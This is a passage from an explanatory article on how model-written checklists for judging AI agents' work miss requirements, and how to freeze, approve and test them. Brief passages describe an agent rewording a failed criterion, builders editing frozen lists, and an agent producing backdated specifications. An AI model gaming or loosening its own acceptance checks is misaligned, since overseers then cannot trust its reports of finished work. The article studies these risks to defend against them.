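| Subjective | Items use words like "good" without anything objective to anchor them | 52.6% | 86.7% |
| Non-atomic | Items bundle several requirements together or are hard to score consistently | 26.3% | 60.0% |
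| Ungrounded | The checker must verify a fact without enough information to do so | 42.1% | 46.7% |
| Redundant | Two or more items test the same requirement | 26.3% | 23.3% |
| Low signal | Responses of very different quality get similar scores | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| Hackable | A response can easily get top marks without being any better | 0.0% | 13.3% |

The human lists lacked a needed criterion more often than the generated ones. That seems to contradict RubricBench, but the percentages fit a sample of only about 19 human and 30 generated lists, too few to tell which kind is worse. The two kinds also came from different collections with different tasks. The safer conclusion is that omissions are common in both, and that an expert-written list can still be incomplete.

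The last two rows matter most for assessing the risk of false passes. The experts judged that poor work could more easily score well on the generated lists, even though those lists were no more likely to have a gap. Vague wording may be part of the reason, since almost nine in ten generated lists relied on subjective terms.

Qi and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.2 could find these failures when given their definitions. Its F1 score, which is 1 when a detector finds every real case and raises no false alarms, was 0.86 for subjective wording, 0.69 for missing criteria, and 0 for lists that were easy to game. Asking a second model to look for gaps may therefore be worthwhile, but finding none is weak evidence that the list is complete.

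### Consistency is not accuracy

An agent may seem reliable if it applies its own checklist several times and gets the same ticks. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested this on five models from the GPT-4o generation, using a framework called GER-Eval in which a model writes its own criteria for a type of task and then scores texts with them.

When GPT-4o scored summaries of biomedical papers using its own criteria, it gave the same scores 92% of the time whether or not it saw scored examples first. When it used human criteria, its scores had a correlation with human scores of only 0.14 without examples and 0.30 with them, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On casual dialogue, the correlation was about 0.8. These results show that a model can be very consistent on a kind of text where its judgement is poor. They don't directly show how good GPT-4o's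 own criteria were, because the two tests used different criteria.

Models also disagreed about what the criteria meant. When several models applied the same model-written criteria to dialogue, their scores largely agreed, but their scores on the biomedical summaries showed almost no agreement, even on items as basic as accuracy. If a second model reaches a different verdict, it may only be interpreting the item differently.

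The criteria in GER-Eval were broad qualities such as coherence and relevance, and most of the ones models wrote matched criteria people had chosen. Models seem able to identify what makes work good in general, but RubricBench suggests they have more trouble working out what a particular request needs.

### When a generated list helps

An imperfect list can still be better than none. In RubricBench, every judge did at least slightly better with its own list. But the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a case in which GPT-4o's accuracy on another benchmark fell from 55.6% to 42.9% when it used simple generated lists.

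*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) examines when checklists help. GPT-4o wrote checklists in six ways, and eight models used them. Each model first judged every case ten times without a checklist. The researchers then used the checklist only where those ten verdicts disagreed, on the theory that a checklist is most useful when a judge is unsure.

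This selective use of checklists brought a statistically significant improvement in 20 of 48 combinations of model and method when the models compared two responses, but in none when they scored single responses from 1 to 5. No way of writing checklists was best in every case. Judging finished work is more like scoring a single response, since there is usually no other version to compare it with, although the verdict is complete or incomplete rather than a score from 1 to 5.

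Furuhashi and colleagues also manually compared generated items with human-written ones, and more than half appeared in both sets. That is a better result than RubricBench's, possibly because many of the human items here checked things the request had stated outright, such as a length of about 250 words, while RubricBench favoured requests with unstated requirements. Some of the extra generated items covered important points the request had not stated.

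The researchers then looked at items that had made a model's scores differ more from the human scores. They judged more than 85% of a sample of these items to be usable, and most of the usable ones overlapped with human criteria. The human scores were themselves inconsistent, so an item that lowers agreement with them may still be right. Deleting items only because they lower agreement could create new gaps.

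### Reading a generated list for omissions

The studies suggest some habits for someone who has a model-written list in front of them and wants to know what is missing.

1. Before opening the list, write down two or three faults that would make the work unacceptable, and then look for an item that would catch each one. Reading the list first makes it easy to accept the model's idea of what matters.

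2. Go through the request more than once, looking for something different each time. In the download example, a list of the people involved (the customer, a colleague, another customer, a visitor with no account) leads quickly to the missing criterion. A list of file types does not.

3. Look for things that must not happen. Of the agent's six criteria, only the last keeps anyone away from a document.

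4. Check whether an honest "this can't be done" or "I need to know the interest rate first" could pass. If it couldn't, the list rewards an agent for guessing or overclaiming.

5. Where an item depends on a fact or a number, make sure it gives the right value or says where to find it.

6. Try to describe bad work that would earn every tick. Tkachenko and colleagues built this into their procedure by having a model write deliberately poor responses that a list might overlook, and turning the faults into new items. This brought the scores closer to those from expert lists. Checking the list against the explicit requirements of the request, which sounds like the more obvious step, made no difference on average.

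A reader who does all this will still miss some omissions, because spotting them takes specialist knowledge. In one assignment that Karkehabadi and colleagues used to develop their method, a fifth of the remaining gaps needed knowledge from outside the documents. A firm that has never dealt with data protection law, for example, will probably have to ask someone who has.

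## Set and approve the criteria before the work starts

A gap in a checklist costs least to close before the builder starts. Nobody has finished work to defend yet, so nobody is tempted to fit the list to it. The procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the request in the words of the person who wants the work, and add whatever they say when asked about it.
2. Draft the criteria from that text alone, without looking at any code, draft or sample answer.
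3. Note beside each criterion where it comes from.
4. List the open questions, meaning the points on which the request is silent or allows more than one reading.
5. Have someone other than the builder answer the questions and approve the list. This should be the person who made the request, or someone who can speak for them.
6. Freeze the list.

### Asking about the request

Agents have become fairly good at getting requirements from a client. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks based on real commissions from the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request and could ask a simulated client as many questions as it chose before writing any code, but none afterward. The researchers tested its understanding in a separate run so that their questions could not give it hints. GPT-6 Astra, the best of nine models, scored 87.5%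 on understanding, and its software passed every acceptance test on 67 of the 100 tasks.

The simulated client had the complete requirements from the start, whereas a real client may never have thought about a given point. Li and colleagues also found that, in the original conversations between clients and freelancers, an average of 69% of missing requirements came up in the first quarter of the recorded period. Asking early therefore catches most of them, but the procedure also needs a way to add those that come up later.

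### The Verification Contract

Sion and April propose a document that covers the drafting, the open questions and the approval. They call it a Verification Contract, and it states what someone must demonstrate before anyone accepts the system. It has four parts:

- The requirement, taken from the specification.
- Guarantees, which are claims that a test could prove false.
- The required evidence, including the technique and the threshold for passing.
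- Open questions, so that nobody settles an ambiguity silently.

"No request by one user returns a document owned by another" is a guarantee in this sense because one such request would refute it, whereas no single observation would refute "Access to documents is secure."

An agent on the checking side may draft the contract, but a person has to approve it before coding starts. The contract's length depends on the number of requirements and risks rather than the amount of code, so a person can still read it when the code is too long to review.

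A short contract for the download feature might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | "Let users download their documents." |
| Requirement 1 | Users can download their own documents and nobody else's. Source: the word "their". |
| Guarantee 1.1 | A visitor who has not signed in never receives a file. |
| Guarantee 1.2 | For any two customers A and B, no request by A returns a document that belongs to B, whether A clicks a button, edits the web address or follows an old link. |
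| Evidence for 1.1 and 1.2 | Tests request every document while signed out and from another customer's account, and none succeeds. When someone deletes the ownership check from a copy of the code, at least one test fails. |
| Open question 1 | If several employees of a customer have separate logins, does a document belong to the employee or to the company? |
| Open question 2 | May the firm's support staff open customers' documents? |
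| Requirement 2 | Users get back the file they uploaded. Source: "download their documents". |
| Guarantee 2.1 | The downloaded file matches the upload byte for byte. |
| Evidence for 2.1 | A program compares the two files for PDF, Word and JPEG. |
| Open question 3 | The application compresses photographs on upload. Is the compressed copy acceptable? |

The access rule missing from the agent's six criteria is now guarantee 1.2. Naming a source for requirement 1 makes the drafter notice the word "their" and ask whose documents a user may open. The agent's criterion about visitors who haven't signed in remains as guarantee 1.1, but it no longer appears to cover all of access control.

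Suppose the firm answers the first question by saying that a document belongs to the employee who uploaded it. The drafter then adds a guarantee that colleagues cannot open one another's files, which must be tested with two accounts at the same company. This rules out the earlier misreading of "user" as the customer company.

The format can't ensure that anyone asks the right questions. Sion and April illustrate it with a document service much like the one in their experiments, and the illustration's open question is whether an administrator may read everything. No agent raised that question in the experiments, which gave the checking agents the specification rather than a contract. Agents that worked from the specification before seeing any code did, however, report at least one open question in 91% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left five points open in the document service,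 and a Claude model working this way raised two of them in most of its runs. The same model raised neither when it saw the code from the start. This is only weak support for drafting the criteria before looking at a solution, since a GPT model that also began with the specification raised neither.

### What approval can do that testing cannot

Tests derived from the specification cannot close the requirement gap, because they assume the specification is correct. Someone has to compare the specification with the request, part of which is known only to people at the firm. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that this is why only the user can say whether a specification is correct.

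Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One reading keeps a single 2 and gives 1, 2, 3, 4. Another drops every number that occurs more than once and gives 1, 3, 4. A program for either reading can pass all its own tests, but asking the user a single question would settle which reading is right.

It is easier to answer a concrete question like this well than to review a list of abstract rules. Lahiri describes a system called TiCoder, which generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. In a study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it. The problems were small and the developers approved tests rather than checklist items, but the same approach applies to checklists. The firm's owner might approve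 "access is restricted by ownership" without much thought, but is less likely to do so when asked, "Ana and Ben work for the same customer, and Ben pastes in the address of Ana's contract. Does he get the file?"

Reviewers can also approve criteria that are incomplete. Lahiri cites a formal specification for finding the elements that two lists share, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. A program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. Each clause was true, so the reviewers had to notice that one was missing. An automated check found the omission by altering correct outputs and testing whether the specification rejected them.

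### Tying each criterion to its source

Qin, Yin and Wang (2026) automated source tracing in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*. To measure how far agents got on tasks they failed, the researchers needed a separate checklist for each of 87 tasks. People wrote general rules once, and a model applied them to each task's instructions and its official verifier, the program that decides whether a run passes. The model did not see any agent runs, results or reference solutions, and the researchers froze each checklist before scoring any run against it.

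Every checklist item includes a word-for-word quotation from the task instructions and a label for how to check it. Of the 713 items, 82.3% link to an existing test in the verifier, 14.9% need a new automatic test, and 2.8% need judgement. A simple program confirmed that each quotation appeared in the instructions and that each linked test existed.

A second model then scored runs from a pool of 4,455, using only their logs, and abstained on an item when the log held too little evidence. Qin and colleagues evaluated the scores by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen passing run scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one. Guessing gives 0.5. The grounded checklists reached 0.689, and a single overall score from the same model reached 0.619. Five fixed questions used for every task reached 0.613, so splitting the judgement into parts did not by itself improve on the overall score.

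The advantage is modest and may be due to chance, with a paired estimate of 0.056 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.002 to 0.118. However, on 96 runs that people had also assessed, the grounded scores agreed with people's preferences between two runs 73% of the time, compared with 61% for the overall score.

Requiring an agent to quote its source for each criterion is most useful for keeping out invented requirements. If the source is "let users download their documents", the agent would have trouble including a rule that every download must finish within one second, because nothing in the source supports it.

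But nobody can quote a requirement that was never written down. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions and the verifier may not capture every valid requirement. On SWE-bench, where the instructions are bug reports from real projects, 74 pairs of runs each had one success and one failure. In 58 of those pairs, both runs got the same score, partly because the logs were sparse. In one pair, though, both runs met all three criteria drawn from the bug report, and only the project's own tests showed which had succeeded. A firm asking for a new feature usually has no such tests.

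In the download example, the words "their documents" can support the ownership rule, but only after someone has thought of the rule. If the firm's insurer also requires a record of every download, the request contains no words to quote for that requirement, and a strict filter would reject the item. The source note should allow other origins, such as a dated answer from the firm, a law, or the way the application already behaves. An item with no source should go to the approver as a question.

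### Making the freeze hold

Marking a checklist file "frozen" doesn't stop the builder from editing it. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes a technical remedy: a program saves the list, computes its hash and reuses the list unchanged for every piece of work. A hash is a short string calculated from a text, and changing even one character of the text almost certainly changes the hash. Whoever receives the work can therefore check for edits by recalculating the hash and comparing the two. For tests, Anthropic recommends writing and saving a failing test before the agent starts on a fix, then blocking edits to test files or rejecting any change that modifies one.

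The builder should also be unable to change the record of when the criteria were frozen. Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Is This Code Mine?*, studied 18 pairs of students who had to build applications with agents and save each specification before the code it described. Of 277 specifications, 14% were saved in the same change as the code. One team had written none. On the day of the deadline, a student on that team asked the agent for specifications backdated to the start of the project, and the team replaced the project's history. The new version contained 22 changes that added specifications, three of them dated before the project existed. The backdating showed up in GitHub's activity log, which the students could not edit. A small firm can get much the same protection by emailing the approved list to the person who will accept the work.

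The students' specifications also show that a human name on a document can mean little. The method they were taught assigns the specification to the human, but agents saved 69% of the specifications, in one case after the prompt "you can write the spec". Only a third of the students surveyed agreed that the specification was truly theirs.

### When seeing the work changes the criteria

The main objection to freezing a list early is that people often don't know their criteria until they have seen some work. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a study of nine practitioners who had built products on language models. A model had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and described them in a sentence. The participants had up to 40 minutes to build automatic checks for this output with a tool called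 EvalGen.

EvalGen suggested criteria, and participants could edit them, delete them or add their own. Participants graded outputs as good or bad while the tool wrote several candidate checks for each criterion, and it kept the checks that best matched their grades. Seven of the nine participants settled on criteria before grading anything, and the other two graded some outputs first.

Grading outputs then changed participants' criteria, an effect Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Participants wanted new criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they had not foreseen, and they also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first failed any output in which an extracted item was not a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One of the two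 admitted to marking outputs as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades. Even the participants who had graded first kept refining their criteria.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before judging outputs. They compare their study participants to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they read more assignments and regrade the earlier ones.

The study was small and short, and most participants were judging a task the researchers gave them. A firm has more settled views about who may read its customers' contracts than a volunteer has about proper nouns in tweets. Criteria about tone or quality probably drift more than criteria about access. Still, five of the nine participants showed each kind of drift, so a firm's criteria could drift too.

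It is also unclear why the participants changed "all" to "most". They may have realized that they had never minded occasional exceptions, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could deliver. The new wording alone doesn't show which happened, and the same problem arises when an agent rewords a criterion after its code fails.

### Amending a frozen list

A frozen list can allow for drift if people amend it openly. For each amendment, they log the old and new wording, the reason and the name of the approver, who is never the builder. The checker then applies the new list to all earlier work, including work that had passed. *RECLAIM* (2026) uses a similar rule for its benchmark, which tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine learning papers. The benchmark's audit checklist has been frozen since 16 July 2026, and any change requires a new version and a fresh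 audit of the affected runs.

This rule also works well when criteria are added later. Suppose the firm tries the first version of the download feature and realises that people who have left a customer's company can still sign in and download its files. The firm adds a guarantee to prevent this, and the first version now fails. The agent met the old list, but the firm still needs the problem fixed.

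The rule also helps when someone reinterprets a criterion. Someone who relaxes "all" to "most" has to give a reason and regrade everything under the new wording, so nobody needs to mark an output as bad just to be consistent. But the rule doesn't ensure that the reason is good, and an approver tired of delays may accept whatever the agent can manage.

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested versions of two of these safeguards. Models proposed the amendments, and fixed rules accepted or rejected them. The checklists were used to judge reports on security problems in 12 cloud systems. The systems were invented, so the researchers knew which reports were right.

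The first safeguard tested each revised list on 36 reports with known answers and rejected the revision if the results got noticeably worse. It stopped most of the damage, but it accepted one revision that changed no verdict on those 36 reports, even though the share of correct reports that passed on the other systems fell from 96% to 71%. The second safeguard blocked deletion or rewording of any item that came from a person or from labelled examples. It preserved the important items but let in some new ones that failed correct reports. Protecting those items and also testing each proposed change on labelled reports worked best, keeping 9 of 10 series of revisions within five percentage points of their starting quality.

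Applying an amended list to earlier work protects the firm only as far as that work is varied. If every earlier test used a single account, rerunning those tests will not reveal a weakened access rule. The source notes are a separate protection, because an item based on the firm's own words should not change without the firm's consent.

Amendments also take time, especially when people do the checking. Where the criteria are mostly a matter of taste, as with marketing copy, it may be faster to have an agent produce a few throwaway samples, let the client react to them, and finalize the list before the work begins. *RubricCraft* (2026) takes a related approach, deriving criteria from attempted solutions.

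### Who should write and approve the list

| How the list is made | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| People write it | Expert time on every task | It misses faults the writer did not foresee |
| A model drafts it and a person approves it | Model use, plus time to answer questions and read the list | The person accepts the model's idea of what matters |
| A model drafts it and a model reviews it | Model use only | It moves towards the model's own standard |

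The handwritten lists in Asgari and colleagues' study passed 97% of correct reports but caught none of the 12 reports that left out a real risk the writer had not been told about. Lists with an open-ended item, which required the report to mention every other real weakness, caught all 12. People who write lists by hand could easily add an item like this, although a checker needs enough information to apply it.

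Unreviewed checklists drafted by models had the opposite problem and passed only 6% of correct reports. Most of the wrong failures came from requirements that weren't part of the task, such as advice on how to fix each weakness. An approver should therefore look for items to delete as well as items to add.

Asking a model to review the list did not solve either problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the handwritten lists for ambiguity and gaps over four rounds, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. When the lists included the open-ended item, it deleted that item for nearly every system, once calling it "the vague completeness check". The share of unforeseen omissions caught then fell from 100% to 25% in one trial and 8% in another. All the reviewers were Claude models and the security reports were artificial, but the lists also became too strict on two sets of human-labelled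 texts. Reviewers that could only delete or merge items did much less harm.

A model reviewer may do better with more information. *RubricArmor* (2026) shows the reviewer the same answer graded under the old and new lists, and instructs it to reject restrictions that the task does not support. This method still relies on a model's judgement of what the task supports, as does Anthropic's system, in which a coding agent and a testing agent agree between themselves on what "done" means.

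For most work, it is sensible to have a model draft the criteria and a person approve them. *Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering* (Abbasi, Ihantola and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which up to four models draft criteria side by side, and a person selects, edits or regenerates them before submitting a final version. The researchers do not claim that this makes the criteria more accurate, but the tool logs the person's changes. A long run of drafts approved without edits would be a reason to ask whether anyone had read them.

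The approver should focus on the open questions and on items without a source. If a false pass could expose customers' contracts, someone at the firm should write the access rules before looking at the model's draft. Review by a model alone is reasonable when a wrong verdict would do little harm, such as for a script that someone will use once and check by eye.

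## Test the list on work of known quality

An approved checklist can still pass bad work or fail good work, and rereading it is a poor way to find out. A more direct test is to apply it to work whose quality someone already knows: some that is right, some that is wrong, and some that was right until someone seeded a fault in it. Two rates summarise the result:

false-pass rate = wrong pieces that passed ÷ all wrong pieces

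false-fail rate = right pieces that failed ÷ all right pieces

Either rate is useless alone. An empty list never fails right work, and a list with an impossible item never passes wrong work.

Something other than the list has to establish which pieces are right. For example, someone might have tried the download feature by hand from two accounts, or broken it on purpose. The rates also depend on which pieces go into the test, since any list looks good against work that is obviously broken. The rates don't show how often a completed list is wrong in everyday use, which needs a separate estimate.

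### Mutation analysis

Programmers have long had the same problem with tests, because a program can pass them all without showing whether they would catch a mistake. Mutation analysis, which dates from the 1970s, checks the tests by adding mistakes on purpose. A tool or a person makes many copies of a working program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a deleted line or a reversed condition. If at least one test fails on a mutant, the tests have "killed" it. If every test passes, the mutant survives, and the tests can't detect that kind of mistake.

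Some changes make no difference. If the firm's database already refuses to hand over other people's documents, deleting a second ownership check from the download code alters nothing, and no test could notice. Testers call such copies equivalent mutants and leave them out of the count:

mutation score = mutants killed ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

Suppose a correct version of the download feature handles each request in four steps:

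1. If the visitor has not signed in, show the login page.
2. If the document does not exist, show the "not found" page.
3. If the document belongs to someone else, refuse.
4. Send the file.

Five mutants of this version, judged by the agent's original six criteria, give these results:

| Change | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete step 1 | A visitor who has not signed in gets a refusal instead of the login page | Killed by criterion 6 |
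| Delete step 2 | A request for a missing document crashes | Killed by criterion 5 |
| Delete step 3 | Any customer can open any document | Survives |
| Reverse step 3 | Owners can't open their own documents | Killed by criteria 2, 3 and 4 |
| Drop the last byte in step 4 | Files arrive incomplete | Killed by criterion 3 |

The mutation score is 4 out of 5, but the surviving mutant is the one that exposes customers' contracts. The score counts every mutant equally, so someone has to read the list of survivors.

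Deleting each step in turn is mechanical, so it would have exposed the missing criterion even if nobody had been thinking about privacy. But it required a correct version with an ownership check to delete. If only the agent's leaky version is available, no deletion reveals the gap, and someone has to think of the fault. Seeded faults may also be easier to catch than real ones. *RubricCraft* cites a 2014 study by Just and colleagues, which found that tests' success at catching seeded faults correlates with their success at catching real ones, but that study was about program tests, not checklists that a model applies.

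The criterion that failed is worth recording along with the overall verdict. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited correct answers so that each violated one known criterion, then had two models judge every item on the list. When the models judged each item separately, they marked the broken item and no other in only 27% and 34% of cases. Telling them which broader heading each item came under raised this to 31% and 37%. The measure is strict, since one extra mark counts as a miss, but the results suggest that a list can reject faulty work for the wrong reason, which would lead the builder to repair something that wasn't broken.

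### Six criteria against four attempts

Mutants of a correct program mostly test for false passes. To find false fails, the test also needs right work that someone did differently. Suppose four agents each build the download feature, and a person tries each version by hand:

- Attempt A works and lets users open only their own documents.
- Attempt B is the same except that it has no ownership check, so it leaks other users' documents.
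- Attempt C checks ownership but corrupts Word files.
- Attempt D works and checks ownership, but the user clicks a link labelled "Save a copy" instead of a "Download" button.

A and D are right, and B and C are wrong. The original list gives this grid:

| Criterion | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Download" button beside each document | Met | Met | Met | Not met |
| 2. File keeps its original name | Met | Met | Met | Met |
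| 3. File is identical to the upload | Met | Met | Not met | Met |
| 4. Every file type works | Met | Met | Not met | Met |
| 5. Missing document gives "not found" page | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| 6. Visitor who has not signed in gets the login page | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Verdict | Complete | Complete | Incomplete | Incomplete |
| Correct verdict | Complete | Incomplete | Incomplete | Complete |

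The attempt with the leak gets the same ticks as the good version and passes, while D fails because of a label. One of the two wrong attempts passes and one of the two right attempts fails, so the false-pass and false-fail rates are both 50%.

The repair takes two changes. The firm adds criterion 7, "No request by one customer returns a document that belongs to another." It also confirms that it doesn't care about the label, and criterion 1 becomes "A signed-in user can start a download of each document from their documents page." The checker then regrades all four attempts:

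| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1, reworded | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Criteria 2 to 6 | Met | Met | 3 and 4 not met | Met |
| Criterion 7, new | Met | Not met | Met | Met |
| Verdict | Complete | Incomplete | Incomplete | Complete |

Regrading only B would have been a mistake, because a new item can fail work that was fine. If criterion 7 had required the "not found" page whenever someone requests another person's document, a version that correctly shows "you don't have permission" would have failed.

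The list gave the correct verdict on all four attempts, but the firm had changed it to suit them, so a fair test needs new attempts. The earlier version that misread "user" as the customer company would still pass all seven criteria.

### How RubricCraft uses differences between attempts

RubricCraft, which Microsoft researchers described in October 2026, automates much of this process. It looks for four kinds of defect, each of which shows up as a pattern across attempts:

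| Defect | Pattern | In the download grid |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair | Attempts that do what the task intends fail the item | Criterion 1 fails attempt D |
| Incomplete | Attempts differ in a way that matters and no item covers | A and B differ only in the ownership check |
| Non-discriminating | Every attempt gets the same verdict | Criteria 2, 5 and 6 |
| Non-checkable | The checker can't base a verdict on the evidence, so repeated checks disagree | None here, but "downloading is easy" would be one |

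A non-discriminating item can still be useful. All four agents remembered the login page, but the next one might forget it, so the firm still needs criterion 6. RubricCraft therefore treats a lack of discrimination as a reason to review the item, not as proof of a defect.

Comparing attempts can reveal requirements that are easy to miss when reading a list. In an invented example from the paper, a user asks for a column of totals in a spreadsheet. One attempt uses formulas and another contains the same numbers as fixed values. Both satisfy "each total equals the sum of that row", but only the formulas stay correct when someone edits the data.

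The system runs a loop with four roles:

1. A solver produces several attempts at the task, preferably with different models and settings. If all the attempts are strong, or all weak, the grid has little to show.
2. A grader applies every criterion to every attempt and gives evidence for each verdict.
3. An analyser looks for the four defects and estimates how much each would change the grades.
4. A fixer rewords, adds, merges or deletes items, and the new list goes back to the grader.

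The loop stops when most attempts reveal no serious defect, or after a set number of rounds. Ideally the grader uses the same attempts in each round, so that any change in the grades comes from the list.

### The test on 259 spreadsheet tasks

The researchers tried RubricCraft on 259 tasks in which an agent had to debug a workbook, build a financial model or fill in a template. Spreadsheets are hard to grade because so many cells have to be right. In the median task, 142 cells had to match a reference solution and 6,374 others had to stay unchanged.

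GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 each attempted every task, producing 777 workbooks. For comparison, a separate session of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a plain list for each task from the instructions and the source workbook alone. The same GPT-5.6 Sol checker then applied both lists and gave each workbook a grade from 0 to 4. A grade of 3.5 or more counted as a pass, and a grade below 3 as a fail.

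| Error | Workbooks | RubricCraft list | Plain list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed a wrong workbook (under 80% of target cells correct) | 312 | 29.5% | 42.6% |
| Failed a workbook that the benchmark's own program accepted | 190 | 0% | 2.6% |
| Failed a nearly complete workbook (at least 95% of target cells correct) | 331 | 2.4% | 6.6% |

RubricCraft's lists passed 92 wrong workbooks and failed none of the accepted ones, while the plain lists passed 133 wrong workbooks and failed five accepted ones. The difference in false passes is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 19.5 percentage points). But RubricCraft's lists still passed about three in ten of the wrong workbooks, which is too many to accept work without looking at it.

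Requiring full marks cuts false passes to 9.0% for RubricCraft and 12.8% for the plain lists, but only 63.4% of nearly complete workbooks then pass RubricCraft's lists. Some of those workbooks really are unfinished, so the other 36.6% aren't all false fails, but the result shows why a pass mark can't make up for poor criteria.

### Where the improvement came from

The evidence suggests that something other than the loop deserves the credit. The researchers made lists in four ways and used each kind three times to grade the same 242 workbooks by GPT-6 Astra, 105 of which were wrong.

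| How the list was made | Wrong workbooks passed |
|---|---|
| From the instructions and source workbook alone | 47.3% |
| RubricCraft's first draft, with no repair | 32.7% |
| The draft, repaired using attempts by one model | 32.1% |
| The draft, repaired using attempts by three models | 40.6% |

The first draft already achieved almost all of the gain. The model that wrote it had a more carefully designed prompt than the plain list's writer and could also see how the reference solution differed from the source workbook. The headline comparison therefore partly reflects the fact that only one of the writers had seen the answer. The main run also used attempts from only one model, although the method recommends a varied set, and it accepted most first drafts without repairs.

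A firm has no reference solution to show the model writing the list when it wants a new feature, but if it commissions the same report every month, it could reasonably let the model compare last month's source data and approved report when drafting the list. Someone should then check that the list doesn't require incidental choices made in last month's report.

The checker's view of the work mattered about as much as the list. When the checker used RubricCraft's lists on the workbooks as submitted, with formulas but no calculated results, it passed between 43% and 52% of Astra's wrong workbooks, depending on the run. In one workbook about a bond, a model had treated the whole final payment of $15,900 as interest and reported a gain of $15,825 instead of $825. The checker gave this workbook full marks when it saw only the formulas. After Excel had calculated the values, the checker used the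 same list, gave the workbook 2.7 out of 4 and named both errors. A test of a checklist should therefore present the work in the form the checker will see in practice.

### When all the attempts share an error

Repairing the lists using three models' attempts made them pass more workbooks that were counted as wrong, partly because some of those workbooks were correct. The repairs changed 20 lists that the loop had accepted after seeing one model's attempt. Reviewer agents audited 19 of these changes and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 regressions and 4 neutral. They also found that the reference solution was wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks.

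When a reference is wrong, a correct list will disagree with it, and the benchmark counts that as a false pass. On these tasks, the repaired lists passed 61% of Astra's 19 "wrong" workbooks, compared with 11% without the repairs. Part of that increase comes from lists correctly disagreeing with wrong references and part from repairs that made the lists worse, but the figures don't separate the two. Also, the auditors were agents, and the researchers had tuned the repairs on the same workbooks they then graded.

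In one of the regressions, the repaired list accepted a mistake that all three models had made. This can happen because, from inside the loop, a correct criterion that every attempt fails looks much like an unfair one. When several independent attempts contradict a criterion or a reference answer, a person has good reason to recheck it, but the majority may be wrong.

An omission is even harder to notice when every attempt shares it. If all four agents had forgotten the ownership check, comparing their attempts would never have suggested criterion 7. Someone who knows the request could still seed that fault, because seeding doesn't depend on what the attempts get right.

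Choosing checklist items by how well they separate sample answers can also select items that don't fit the task. Qian and colleagues had a program pick among possible revisions to a list, favouring items that distinguished between sample answers and on which different judges agreed. It found that 17.84% of the items picked this way were invalid for the task. Discarding items that didn't fit the task before measuring separation and agreement removed all the invalid ones and kept part of the benefit. A firm would do well to check first whether the request supports an item, and only then whether the item separates good attempts from bad.

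### Attempts built to set levels

People can also build the test work themselves, so they don't have to rely on whatever errors the models make. Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues did this in *PPT-EVAL* (2026) for 30 of the 120 PowerPoint tasks in their benchmark. For each task, annotators made two to four versions of the slides at set levels of completion, and the researchers compared each version's score with the range it should have fallen in.

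| Level | Expected score | Scored in the expected range |
|---|---|---|
| No progress | 0 | 100% |
| Some progress | Above 0 and below 0.5 | 44.44% |
| Significant progress | At least 0.5 and below 1 | 61.54% |
| Perfect completion | 1 | 88.89% |

The scores mostly put the versions in the right order. Their Kendall correlation with the annotators' levels was 0.77, where 1 means two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. The poor results in the middle matter less for a decision to accept or reject, since many came from confusing "some" with "significant" progress, and work at either level is unfinished. The table doesn't show how often unfinished work scored a full 1, which is what someone accepting work most needs to know.

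About one in nine of the supposedly perfect versions scored below 1. Some of these low scores had causes other than the list. In one case, an annotator had edited the wrong slide. In another, the checking model mistook a farmer emoji for a king and rejected it as a symbol of a classless society. A surprising verdict can come from the list, the checker or the sample, so someone needs to look at each verdict before changing the list.

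Annotators also tried different levels of completion while writing the lists. Models wrote the first drafts, and people had to fix more than 81% of them. One task required a slide in the "Three Content" layout, with its text rearranged into three columns and a new column comparing two conditions. The draft list included a check that the layout setting had changed but no check that the text had been moved, so it would have passed a half-finished slide. Writing and reviewing the 120 lists took about 150 hours, or an hour and a quarter each. That is much less than FrontierCode's 40 hours per task, but still too long for many small jobs.

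### Searching again for missing items

For GAMUT, a benchmark from Meta, a model checks the lists for gaps without using any attempted answers. The benchmark has 1,813 questions that someone wearing smart glasses might ask about what they see, each with a list of what a complete answer should contain. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) describe how a model drafts each list from web research and then reviews it in two stages. It first checks every source and flags sets that look incomplete, such as a single ingredient from a longer recipe. It then researches the question again from scratch because, according to its instructions, a model that starts from a flawed draft tends to stay anchored to it. The model combines both sets of findings into a new list, which people revise.

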